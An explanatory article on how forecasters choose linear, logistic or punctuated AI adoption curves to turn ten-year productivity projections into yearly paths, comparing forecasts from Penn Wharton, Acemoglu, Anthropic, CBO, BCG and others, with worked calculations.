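# The shape of the AI adoption curve: how forecasters choose it and what evidence can settle it

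## From a ten-year total to a yearly path

An adoption curve plots the share of firms, workers or tasks that use a technology against time. Economists have drawn such curves for the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. Forecasters of AI's economic effects need one too, because a technology raises output only where people use it. Yet many forecasts reach readers as a single ten-year number, called a cumulative projection, which gives the total effect by an end date but not its timing.

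Arnon estimates that by 2035 generative AI will make total factor productivity and GDP 1.5% higher than they would have been without it. This is a typical ten-year total, and it comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a brief from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania).

A budget office can't work out the gain for 2028 from the 1.5% alone. That total fits ten equal steps of 0.15 points from 2026 to 2035, and it equally fits a gain that comes all at once in 2026 or in 2035. Ignoring the economy's other growth, the extra output over ten years adds up to about 15% of one year's GDP if the whole gain comes at the start of 2026, a little over 8% if it comes in equal steps, and 1.5% if it all comes in 2035. Arnon also publishes a yearly path, with the largest contribution in 2032.

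In Arnon's projection, the gain keeps growing after 2035, reaching nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Only about two fifths of the 2075 gain arrives by 2035. A ten-year total is one point on the curve, and treating it as the top adds an assumption.

### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook gives the standard way to compute its growth:

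TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of costs × capital growth) − (labour's share of costs × labour growth)

Say output grows 3% in a year, capital 3% and labour 1%, with cost shares of 0.4 and 0.6. Capital accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.6. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as new technology, so AI's contribution can't be read directly from the series.

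Labour productivity, the more familiar measure, is output per hour worked. It can rise because each worker has more equipment, even if TFP is unchanged. A forecast of a 1.5% rise in labour productivity is therefore different from a forecast of a 1.5% rise in TFP.

### Three shapes

The plainest way to fill in the years is the linear path:

A(t) = A0 + bt

Here A(t) is the adoption share after t years, A0 is the starting share, and b is the constant annual step. If 10% of workers use a tool in 2026 and b is 4 points, 30% use it in 2031 and 50% in 2036. Because the steps are equal, proportional growth shrinks over time. The first step increases the number of users by 40%, and the last by less than 9%. A straight line is useful because it needs only two numbers, but it has no ceiling. Since a share cannot pass 100%, the forecaster has to choose where to stop it.

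The logistic path, or S-curve, has the ceiling built in:

A(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off, and raising it stretches the curve upward. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of L and grows fastest, so changing it moves the whole curve earlier or later. Raising the growth rate k fits the same climb into fewer years. With L at 60%, k at 0.5 and t0 in 2031, adoption is about 5% in 2026, 30% in 2031 and 55% in 2036. At its steepest, it rises by kL/4, or 7.5 percentage points a year.

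Pierre François Verhulst devised the logistic curve in the 1830s for populations that run short of resources, and the reasoning carries over to technology. The curve's slope is kA(1 − A/L), so new adoption is proportional to the number of existing users, A, from whom others learn, and to the room left below the ceiling, L. Growth is close to exponential early on, when there is plenty of room, and slows as adoption nears the ceiling.

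The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k years, or nearly nine years when k is 0.5. Analysts often quote that duration, but they also use other rules to date "take-off" and "maturity". Levinson's *The ‘b’s’ Knees* shows that the common symmetric rules all place these dates at fixed percentages of the ceiling, such as 12% and 88%, or 21% and 79%. So two analysts using different rules can date take-off differently on the same curve.

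Levinson also fitted three joined straight lines to an exact logistic curve. The lines joined within about a tenth of a year of the points where the curve's tangent at its midpoint meets zero and the ceiling, so an S-curve is close to a flat line, a sloping line and another flat line. Within 1/k years of the midpoint, the tangent differs from the curve by less than 2% of the ceiling. Forecasters who prefer the line and those who prefer the S-curve can therefore agree about the middle of a diffusion and still disagree widely about its beginning and end.

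A punctuated path has long flat or slow stretches broken by one or more jumps. With a single jump of size J at date T:

A(t) = A0 + bt before T, and A0 + bt + J from T onward, with b at or near zero

Loch and Huberman (1999), in *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*, gave one account of how such a path could arise. In their model, an old and a new technology both improve gradually, and people repeatedly choose between them based on perceived performance. Each technology also works better the more people use it. This creates two stable states, with nearly everyone on either the old technology or the new one, and the population can shift suddenly from one to the other. The date of the shift depends on how fast each technology improves and how strongly the system resists switching. If resistance is high, adoption can trail well behind the new technology's catching up in performance,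 and the better technology may never spread widely.

A steep enough logistic curve also looks like a jump. With k at 5, the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes under eleven months. But the early growth rate on a logistic path gives a forecaster some information about k, and so about the speed of the later climb, whereas the flat stretch before the jump on a punctuated path gives none about T or J.

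### Users, depth of use and output

All of these formulas need a quantity to plot, and published figures for "AI adoption" mix up several. The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64, covers two of them. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. This second share measures depth of use, meaning how much of their work people do with AI, and is about a sixth as large as the share of workers who use it.

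Firms show the same gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which asks firms about AI use every two weeks. It found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three functions or fewer.

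Depth still falls short of an effect on output. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, set out the connection as a sum over all the tasks in the economy:

output gain = sum of (task's share of work × share of workers using AI for it × gain where they use it)

Suppose a task makes up 2% of all work. If 30% of the people who do it use AI and the gain is 25%, the task adds 0.15% to output. Raising any of these three factors raises the total, so output can keep growing after the number of users levels off, either because existing users apply AI to more of their tasks or because the tools improve. Existing users have room to apply AI to more tasks. Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". Four in five detailed occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six has a rate above 70%, and no detailed task does.

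Time savings are more closely tied to output than the other two measures, but less reliable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that AI saved 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The survey asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, and counts non-users as saving nothing. If firms had produced the same output with 2.2% fewer hours, TFP would be about 1.3% higher, using the labour share of 0.6 from the example above. That is already most of the gain Arnon projects for 2035.

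Most executives do not report a gain like that. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 89% said AI had had no effect on their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years. Perhaps workers overestimate the time they save, or spend it on things that don't increase the firm's sales. Either way, a forecaster who projects output directly from a curve of users, or even of hours saved, skips the step of estimating how much AI use raises output.

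### Level and growth

"1.5% higher by 2035" describes the level of the economy compared with what it would have been, while "1.5% growth a year" describes a rate. Readers who confuse the two can be wrong by a factor of ten. Syverson (2026) notes that American labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, and calculates that a decade at the faster pace would leave GDP per capita 7% higher than otherwise. That 7% difference in level comes from an extra 0.7 points of growth each year, while Arnon's 1.5% difference needs an average of only 0.15 points a year.

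Arnon multiplies AI's long-run effect on TFP by the adoption rate, which he defines as the share of profitably automatable tasks for which firms already use AI. If the long-run effect is 2%, TFP is 0.2% higher at 10% adoption than it would have been without AI, and 1% higher at 50% adoption. If adoption then stays at 50% for five years, TFP remains 1% higher, but AI adds nothing to growth in those years because its contribution to growth depends on how much adoption rises each year.

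The three shapes therefore produce different growth figures. A linear path adds the same amount to growth every year until adoption stops rising. An S-curve adds little at first, most around the midpoint and little again near the ceiling, so its contribution to growth forms a hump. With the 2% long-run effect and k at 0.4, the hump peaks at 0.2 percentage points a year. A punctuated path puts nearly all the added growth into one or two years. Arnon's projected growth contributions form a hump, after which growth falls back almost to its old trend while the level stays up. Growth remains slightly above that trend because the sectors most exposed to AI also grow faster and come to make up more of the economy.

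This arithmetic holds the gain from each use constant, but in practice that gain will change. Arnon assumes that labour cost savings will rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, so part of the effect comes later than it would if only adoption mattered.

Measurement adds another delay. Firms that adopt a broad new technology spend heavily on training and reorganisation. Syverson explains that national accounts record those costs but mostly miss the valuable asset they create, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when firms draw on that asset. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that measured productivity could stay too low for well over a decade. Flat productivity statistics are therefore weak evidence that adoption is flat.

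### What a three-year plan needs

Someone planning for 2027 to 2029 needs to know how much of the total falls in those years. Equal steps put 0.45 of the 1.5 points there, whereas a punctuated path could put almost none or almost all of them there. Timing matters more for jobs. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?*, the economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace 6–7% of workers and to raise unemployment by 0.6 points if the change takes a decade, with much larger effects if more of it comes early.

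To settle the choice of shape, a forecaster would have to write down in advance what each path implies for a specific measure on a specific date. Those values would have to differ by more than the survey's error, and the result would have to arrive before the plan is due. A close fit to past data is not enough, because a short record can fit all three paths. Nor can a curve settle the choice if the forecaster raises its ceiling each time the data exceed it.

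## How published forecasts divide the total

The simplest division is by ten. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise TFP by about 0.7% over ten years, and put the yearly average at about 0.064 points. He reaches the total by multiplying four numbers. AI could affect about 20% of the economy's work, and firms would find it worth automating 23% of that. Where they do, labour costs fall by 27%, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of the tasks concerned:

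0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

The ten years come from a judgement about how long firms will need to automate that 23%, not from any of the four numbers. If firms needed only five years, the total would still be 0.7%, but it would come at 0.14 points a year and stop after the fifth. Arnon uses the same 23% in the Penn Wharton projection but treats it as the share that firms will eventually automate, with no deadline. So the yearly average holds if Acemoglu is right about the decade, but the gain in any single year could be higher or lower.

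Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached a much larger figure, also spread over ten years. Its paper *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* estimates that current models could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points over that period, which would double the growth rate since 2019. The researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in its conversations would have taken people without AI (about 90 minutes on average) and how much AI shortened them (by about 80%), then scaled the savings up to the whole economy.

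Anthropic states that the calculation leaves out the rate of adoption and so is not a prediction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* lists the assumptions: everyone in the US economy adopts AI, while AI capabilities and workers' skills stay as they are. The underlying result is therefore a total gain of about 18 points from universal use, and the annual figure depends on the number of years chosen to spread it over. The gain would be 0.9 points a year over twenty years, or 3.6 over five. Nothing in the conversation data supports one period over another.

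Anthropic later cut its estimate by about half to account for tasks at which Claude fails. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Claude succeeds at roughly 60% of tasks under an hour long sent through Anthropic's programming interface, and about 45% of those over five hours. Accounting for failures lowers the total but doesn't help show when it will be reached.

### The Congressional Budget Office's tenth of a point

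The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the economic and budget projections that Congress works from, first included a productivity adjustment for AI in its February 2026 baseline, according to the CSIS commentary *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) gives CBO's forecast as a total, with output in 2036 1% higher than it would have been without AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives it as an annual rate, with AI adding 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade.

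The two forms agree once the effect on investment is included. The nonfarm business sector is about three quarters of the economy, so 0.1 points of extra TFP growth a year there directly adds about 0.075 points to GDP growth, or 0.75% to GDP after ten years. Faster TFP growth also encourages firms to invest, which adds the rest. Dynan and colleagues calculate that 0.5 extra points of TFP growth a year in that sector would raise GDP by about 5% after a decade, so 0.1 points would raise it by about 1%.

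Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes CBO's reason for spreading the gain out, which is that such technologies "typically take years to integrate into business processes", so their effects are gradual. This is a reason not to expect a sudden jump, but the annual steps could still be equal or start small and grow, and the difference affects the budget. CSIS cites CBO's rule of thumb that a sustained change of 0.1 points in productivity growth moves the ten-year deficit by roughly $300 billion. If the yearly steps instead rose in a straight line from 0.02 points to 0.18, productivity would end at the same level, but the extra output accumulated over the ten years would be about 27% smaller. If the deficit moves in proportion to output, the saving would fall to about $220 billion.

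CBO's published growth rates can't show which of these paths is closer to its forecast, because AI is only one influence on them. CBO (2026) has real GDP growing 2.2% in 2026 and 1.8% in 2027, in 2028 and in each of the later periods, 2029–2030 and 2031–2036. It lists faster productivity growth from wider use of generative AI among several factors that offset each other, including slow growth of the labour supply as the population ages. CBO's earlier January forecast says AI adoption supports growth in 2027 and 2028, countering weaker immigration and the fading stimulus of the 2025 tax and spending law. At least some of the gain therefore comes early in the decade.

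Potential GDP, the output the economy could sustain with labour and capital fully employed, does not isolate AI's contribution. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows potential GDP growing 2.1% a year through 2030 and 1.8% after that, and attributes the slowdown to weaker growth in productivity per worker. This does not imply that AI's contribution peaks and then falls. Growth in productivity per worker also depends on investment and on all other sources of TFP, so that growth could slow while AI's contribution rises.

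The timing is even less certain after 2036, because CBO has not published an estimate of AI's effect in later decades. Dynan and colleagues model scenarios that add 0.5 or 1 percentage point to average annual TFP growth for thirty years, on top of CBO's own assumption. In the 0.5-point scenario, GDP is about 5% higher after one decade, 10% after two and 16% after three, so the addition to growth is nearly constant. They present the scenarios as illustrations and assign them no probabilities.

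Their paper also explains why an even pace is a strong assumption. If demand for a skill falls slowly, some workers retire and new entrants choose other fields, so fewer people lose their jobs than if it falls quickly. They write that the pace of disruption "would matter crucially" for the economy and for policy, and their two scenarios with job losses assume a moderate pace. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the size of the fiscal benefit depends on how uneven the path is, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

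### Penn Wharton's hump

Arnon publishes figures for individual years, in which AI adds 0.01 points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032, before its contribution falls to around 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. This hump-shaped path therefore starts well below the equal step of 0.15 points and passes it around 2029. If the contributions rise evenly between the published figures for 2027 and 2030, they total about 0.36 points from 2027 to 2029, compared with 0.45 under equal division.

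The timing comes from four earlier technologies: the PC, the internet, the smartphone and cloud computing. Arnon lines them up by years since the first mass-market product, with the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 as year zero for generative AI. All four spread through the workplace in a similar way, reaching between 40% and 50% of workers by the end of the first decade and growing much more slowly after that. Generative AI was slightly ahead of the earlier technologies in 2024, when about 26% of workers used it. Fast adoption in the first decade and slow adoption afterwards produce the two sides of the hump.

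The four histories measure adoption differently. The PC and internet figures give the share of workers who said they used them at work, while the cloud computing figures give the share of employment in firms that used it at all. For smartphones, Arnon counted an industry as an adopter once 2% of its job advertisements mentioned them. None of these measures the share of tasks done with the technology, which his formula needs. A worker who uses a PC for one task in ten counts as a full user in the historical series but adds very little to the share of tasks. Because a technology usually reaches users before it reaches most of their tasks, a curve based on users will tend to place the productivity gain too early.

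Adoption also explains only part of the projected path. Arnon estimates that generative AI could affect 40% of GDP, twice Acemoglu's figure, mainly because Arnon includes tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of. Automating 23% of that, at today's 25% saving in labour costs and with Acemoglu's labour share of 57%, would raise TFP by about 1.3%. Even complete adoption of today's tools would therefore not produce the 1.5% projected for 2035. The rest must come from savings per task, which rise towards 40% in the model, and from the share of GDP affected, which grows from just under 10% to about 15%. The histories of the PC and the smartphone provide little evidence of how fast either will grow.

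Budget estimates provide a small check. In what he calls a very preliminary analysis, Arnon estimates that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. CBO's rule of thumb, applied to equal steps of 0.15 points, gives about $450 billion. A path that starts slowly should reduce deficits by less than equal steps would, which fits Arnon's lower figure, but the two estimates come from different models and the match may be luck.

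The falling side of the hump also depends on the assumption that AI behaves like an ordinary innovation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain that some innovations raise productivity growth only until the market is saturated. They contrast these with two kinds whose effects last. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and lead people to invent other things. Inventions in the method of invention, such as the microscope, make research itself more productive. If generative AI belongs to either kind, growth might not fall back in the late 2030s. Arnon notes that his model leaves out AI's effect on innovation.

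### Forecasts built on an S-curve

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gives every parameter of its curve in its *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note*, which models the effect of AI on the British economy from 2026 to 2036. The curve is logistic, with a ceiling L of 90.8% of firms and a growth rate k of 0.399. Adoption rises from 8% in 2026 to about 76% in 2036, growing fastest around 2031–2032. At this value of k, adoption takes eleven years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

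The curve then converts a one-off gain into a yearly path. For each industry, BCG multiplies the productivity gain of workers who use AI, the share of the industry's work that AI can affect, and the change in adoption. Adding up the industries gives the gain at the end of the climb. In each earlier year the economy receives a fraction of it:

gain in year t = full gain × (A(t) − A(2026)) / (A(2036) − A(2026))

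The results range from 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year on average, or £400 billion to £1 trillion of additional GDP over the decade. BCG calls the S-curve a central case and says the model shows what Britain could gain if firms adopted AI as fast as they adopted the internet.

BCG built its method on a 2025 OECD study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. That study projects annual labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points for the countries where AI has the most scope, including the United States and Britain. BCG attributes its own lower range to counting only what current AI can do, while the OECD researchers allow for future improvement. Both ranges are ten-year averages, so comparing them shows a difference in the size of the total but not which study projects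 earlier gains.

BCG's three scenarios differ in how deeply firms build AI into their work and in how many industries they do so, but all three use the same adoption curve. The range from £400 billion to £1 trillion therefore includes no uncertainty about timing, even though BCG acknowledges that AI may spread faster or slower than the internet did.

BCG chose the internet because, like AI, it was mainly software, needed little new physical infrastructure and spread as businesses reorganised their work. The starting point deserves as much scrutiny as the comparison. The 8% is the share of British firms that told a government survey they processed data with machine learning, while about 35% of firms in the same survey reported using some form of AI. BCG prefers the lower number because it better reflects the operational use that raises productivity.

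With the same k and L, a 35% start would move the midpoint from late 2031 to early 2027 and cut the increase in adoption over the decade from 68 points to 53. The total would shrink by about a fifth, and most of the rest would arrive in the first half of the decade. The model's lower starting figure also fits awkwardly with BCG's most cautious scenario, in which firms gain from off-the-shelf assistants for writing and customer service. A firm that already uses such an assistant but does not process data with machine learning is a non-adopter in 2026, so the model counts its gain as future growth.

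*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses logistic curves to estimate how exposed 236 American occupations are to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps with tools and limited human direction. Each occupation's score combines what AI can do, how much of the workflow an agent can complete without handing it back to a person, and how far firms in the region have deployed agents. Regional deployment follows a logistic curve. For the San Francisco Bay Area, the steepness k is 0.85, the ceiling L is 92% and the midpoint is early 2024. Seattle, Austin and Boston have a k of 0.62 and a midpoint at the start of 2025, and New York has a k of 0.48 and a midpoint in late 2025.

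The authors then compared their growth rates with data. A logistic curve fitted to nine annual results from McKinsey's survey of companies gave a growth rate, k, of 0.25. Another, fitted to 373 weekly figures for the share of Indeed job advertisements that mention AI, gave 0.13 and a midpoint in 2030. Adoption takes about five years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling at a k of 0.85, eighteen years at 0.25 and thirty-four at 0.13.

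Gupta and Kumar have reasons for not using the fits. McKinsey's series goes back to 2017 and covers every kind of machine learning, so it may be a poor guide to agents. The Indeed series measures demand for workers with AI skills, which can lag or lead the use of AI itself. Neither curve fits closely; they account for 70% and 39% of the variation. Gupta and Kumar therefore treat 0.25 as a lower bound. Their upper bound of about 2.1 comes from the research firm Gartner, which projected that the share of business applications containing AI agents would rise from under 5% in 2025 to 40% by the end of 2026. But this upper bound is itself a forecast, and it counts applications that contain an agent whether or not anyone uses it. Any value between 0.25 and 2.1 would have passed the same test.

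The midpoint has a similar weakness. McKinsey found in mid-2025 that 62% of companies were at least experimenting with AI agents and 23% were scaling them up. Gupta and Kumar use the 62% to argue that the midpoint had already passed, but using the 23% would put it in the future. Their curve also implies that Bay Area firms had deployed agents to 62% of the possible extent by early 2025, when the Census Bureau's national survey found that fewer than one firm in five used AI of any kind.

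They also report how much their results depend on k, which few forecasters do. In the Bay Area, the share of occupations that cross their threshold for moderate risk by 2027 is 2.5% with k at 0.40, 71% at 0.85 and 87% at 1.20. The paper describes this range as wide enough to include the discrepancy with the job-advertisement data, but the lowest Bay Area value they tried, 0.40, is still above both fitted values. By 2030 the shares are closer together, at 70%, 93% and 94%, as is usual when forecasters agree about the ceiling and disagree about the speed.

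Gupta and Kumar support their parameters by pointing out that employment in administrative and support businesses fell 9.3% in the Bay Area in the year to early 2025, while it changed much less in New York. This fits with adoption being further along in the Bay Area, but a slow curve can produce the same ordering as a fast one. In a more detailed test across 296 pairs of occupation and region, they found no relationship between the scores and employment changes from 2023 to 2024. They attribute this to the early date and predict that the relationship will strengthen in the following year's data. That prediction is a fair test of the scores, but its success would not show that k is 0.85.

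### Where the timing came from

| Forecast | Total | Path | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.7% higher after ten years | Yearly average only, about 0.064 points | Judgement about the horizon |
| Anthropic | About 18 points of labour productivity, later roughly halved | Equal steps of 1.8 points | None; adoption left out |
| CBO | Output 1% higher by 2036 | 0.1 points a year of TFP growth | Businesses take years to integrate new technology |
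| Dynan and colleagues | GDP about 5% higher per decade in the milder scenarios | Constant addition to growth | Illustration |
| Arnon | TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 | Hump, highest in 2032 | Four past technologies |
| BCG | 0.3–0.8 points a year of labour productivity growth | Logistic, k = 0.399 | The internet in Britain |
| Gupta and Kumar | 93% of occupations at moderate risk in the Bay Area by 2030 | Logistic, k = 0.85 | Judgement between a survey fit and a Gartner forecast |

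None of these forecasters used a curve fitted to data on AI adoption. Gupta and Kumar fitted curves to such data but did not use the results. BCG estimated its growth rate from data on the internet, and the only British AI figure in its curve is the starting point. Arnon uses a 2024 survey of AI users to check that AI is roughly keeping pace with earlier technologies, and bases its path after that on those technologies.

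Borrowing from an earlier technology is reasonable when a new one has only a few years of history, and it lets readers see what the forecaster borrowed and argue about it. BCG's note is the best example in the table. Anyone who thinks the internet is the wrong model, or 8% the wrong start, can substitute other numbers and get a different path. An unstated path is harder to criticize. Acemoglu gave a yearly average but no figure for 2028, so nobody can show that he is wrong about that year.

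BCG's k of 0.399 precisely describes how the internet spread, but using it for AI is a guess. It could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction without contradicting anything in BCG's note. The three decimal places make it look more precise than CBO's word "gradual", but they don't make it better supported. The logistic formula also assumes that growth will speed up, peak and slow down, so an S-shaped result from it isn't evidence that AI adoption is S-shaped.

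### The case for equal steps

Spreading a total evenly across years can be justified when a forecaster doesn't know when the gain will come. Suppose she believes that AI will add 1.5% to TFP by 2035, and that the whole gain will come in a single year, equally likely to be any year from 2026 to 2035. The expected gain in each year is then a tenth of the total, or 0.15 points, so equal steps are the average of ten paths that each consist of a single jump. Any other mixture of paths, including S-curves, also averages to equal steps as long as she has no reason to expect a larger gain in one year than in another.

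A linear path also has nothing left to adjust once the total and the end date are fixed, whereas a logistic path still needs a midpoint and a growth rate. Extra parameters can improve a forecast if there is evidence to set them, but otherwise they add another source of error. The estimated share of Bay Area occupations at risk in 2027 rose from 2.5% to 71% when the growth rate k increased from 0.40 to 0.85, and the available data could not rule out the lower growth rate.

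The shape of the curve makes little difference to someone who needs only the ten-year total. With BCG's parameters, the S-curve yields only about 7% less extra output over the ten years than a straight line to the same end point, because slow early years and fast middle years largely cancel out. A model that counts the full gain from the first year overstates the cumulative gain by a factor of about two. BCG says its S-curve avoids this error, but a straight line avoids nearly all of it too.

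Forecasters have some evidence about timing, but it is mixed. Firms need time to reorganise, so early steps should be smaller than later ones, and the forecasts in the table that use an explicit curve for output all start slowly. Two recent findings also favour a slow start. CSIS found that none of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity sped up through 2024, and most executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity. But workers' own estimates of time saved would imply a gain of about 1.3% by mid-2026 if firms turned all of that time into output, more than ten times the gain on Arnon's path. Forecasters who take the workers' estimates at face value should put more of the total in the early years than equal steps would, and those who trust the executives should put less there.

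A null result for 2024 is also weak evidence against a straight line with small annual steps. CSIS argues that the result rules out effects large enough to move whole industries by that year. Steps of 0.1 points a year or less across the whole economy are far smaller, and ordinary variation in productivity growth would hide them. The result does count against a path that delivers a large share of a large total at the start, such as equal steps of 1.8 points beginning in 2024.

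The defence also depends on what the forecast is for. An average over possible paths works well when forecasting a change too early does about as much harm as forecasting it too late, which is roughly true of tax revenue. It works less well for job losses. If AI displaces 6% of workers over ten years, equal steps would displace 0.6% a year, and normal turnover could absorb many of those workers. If the whole 6% comes in one year, and each of the ten years is equally likely, the expected displacement is still 0.6% a year. But nine of the years would require no extra unemployment insurance, and the tenth would require ten times what a planner using the average had budgeted for it.

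## Computing the annual steps

One formula turns a cumulative projection into annual steps, whatever shape the forecaster chooses:

step in year t = total × (A(t) − A(t − 1)) / (A(end) − A(start))

The fraction is year t's share of the whole period's rise in adoption. If adoption rises 68 points over a decade and 3.4 of them come in the first year, that year gets 5% of the total. The formula values every point of adoption equally, early or late, so it leaves out improving tools and the productivity J-curve.

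The forecaster has several choices to make before using it, and this order avoids having to go back:

1. Choose the quantity to plot. For a productivity total, the best quantity is the share of work that people do with AI. The share of firms using AI is easier to find, and BCG uses that.
2. Choose the starting value and its date, from a survey that measures the same quantity.
3. Choose the ceiling.
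4. Choose the period. Ten annual steps need eleven yearly values, because the first is the starting value.
5. Choose the shape, with a growth rate for a logistic path or a jump date for a punctuated one, and compute adoption for every year.
6. Apply the formula to each year and add up the steps. They must sum to the total.

The last step catches arithmetic mistakes but not a wrong choice of start or shape, because the path will still sum to the total.

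### BCG's curve worked through

BCG's published inputs (8% of firms in 2026, L of 90.8%, k of 0.399 and an end date of 2036) cover everything the procedure needs except the midpoint t0. Setting the logistic formula equal to the starting value and rearranging it gives:

t0 = 2026 + ln(L / A(2026) − 1) / k = 2026 + ln(0.908 / 0.08 − 1) / 0.399 ≈ 2026 + 5.86

The midpoint is therefore late 2031, consistent with when BCG expects the fastest growth. The same formula gives adoption in any year. Adoption in 2027 is 0.908 / (1 + exp(0.399 × 4.86)), or 11.4%, so the first annual step is 3.4 percentage points.

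The table compares this S-curve with two other paths that have the same start and end. The linear path rises by a tenth of the total increase each year. The punctuated path is an invented example in which adoption stays at 8% until 2030, then rises in two equal steps, in 2031 and 2032. All figures are percentages of firms or percentage points.

| Year | S-curve: adoption | S-curve: step | Line: adoption | Line: step | Jump: adoption | Jump: step |
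|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.0 | – | 8.0 | – | 8.0 | – |
| 2027 | 11.4 | 3.4 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 21.6 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 28.5 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 29.3 | 7.3 | 35.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2031 | 37.7 | 8.4 | 42.1 | 6.8 | 42.1 | 34.1 |
| 2032 | 46.7 | 9.0 | 48.9 | 6.8 | 76.2 | 34.1 |
| 2033 | 55.6 | 8.9 | 55.7 | 6.8 | 76.2 | 0 |
| 2034 | 63.7 | 8.1 | 62.6 | 6.8 | 76.2 | 0 |
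| 2035 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 69.4 | 6.8 | 76.2 | 0 |
| 2036 | 76.2 | 5.6 | 76.2 | 6.8 | 76.2 | 0 |

The first step on the S-curve is half the size of the first step on the line. The S-curve is furthest below the line in 2029, by 6.5 points, and has caught up by 2033. With BCG's own inputs, adoption still rises by 5.6 points in 2036, more than in 2027 or 2028, and remains 14.6 points below the ceiling, although BCG describes its gains as levelling off towards 2035–2036.

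BCG's most ambitious scenario adds an average of 0.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 8 points over the decade. Multiplying those 8 points by each year's share of the rise gives 0.4 points in 2027, 0.7 in 2029, about 1.05 at the peak in 2032 and 0.65 in 2036.

BCG's main report, *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right* (Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues, 2026), does not show these steps. It gives its three scenarios as constant rates of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 points a year, although the underlying curve is S-shaped. It also compares the middle scenario with the official British forecast of 1% annual productivity growth over the medium term, and concludes that AI would add 70% to that growth. On BCG's curve, AI would add about 0.35 points in 2027 and an average of 0.6 points a year from 2027 to 2031. The average reaches 0.7 only when it includes the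 fast years of the early 2030s.

Applying the same shares to Arnon's 1.5% total gives 0.08 points in 2027, 0.16 in 2030 and a peak of 0.20 in 2032. Arnon's own figures for those years are 0.09, 0.18 and about 0.2, though his total is for 2035, a year earlier. The two forecasts agree closely on timing despite using different models, but they are only partly independent, because the internet is BCG's only comparison technology and one of Arnon's four.

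### What the decade adds up to

Extra output over the decade depends on how long each part of the gain is in place. It can be measured in full-gain years, where one full-gain year is the extra output from a year at the 2036 level. On the linear path, the economy has a tenth of the gain in 2027, two tenths in 2028 and so on up to the whole gain in 2036, which adds up to 5.5 full-gain years. The S-curve gives 5.1. The punctuated path also gives 5.5, with half a full-gain year in 2031 and one in each of the five years after that.

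The line and the jump match because the example puts the jump close to the middle of the decade. If the jump came a year later, the sum would be 4.5, and if it came two years earlier, 7.5. On a punctuated path, each year of error in the jump date adds or removes one full-gain year, which is more than twice the difference between the S-curve and the line.

If a forecaster assumes the full gain in every year from 2027, the ten-year total is ten times the full annual gain, which is 1.95 times the S-curve's total and 1.8 times the line's. In BCG's most ambitious scenario, if the underlying economy stays the same size, a total of £1 trillion over the decade means about £10 billion in 2027 and £195 billion in 2036 on the S-curve. Counting £195 billion in every year would give £1.95 trillion.

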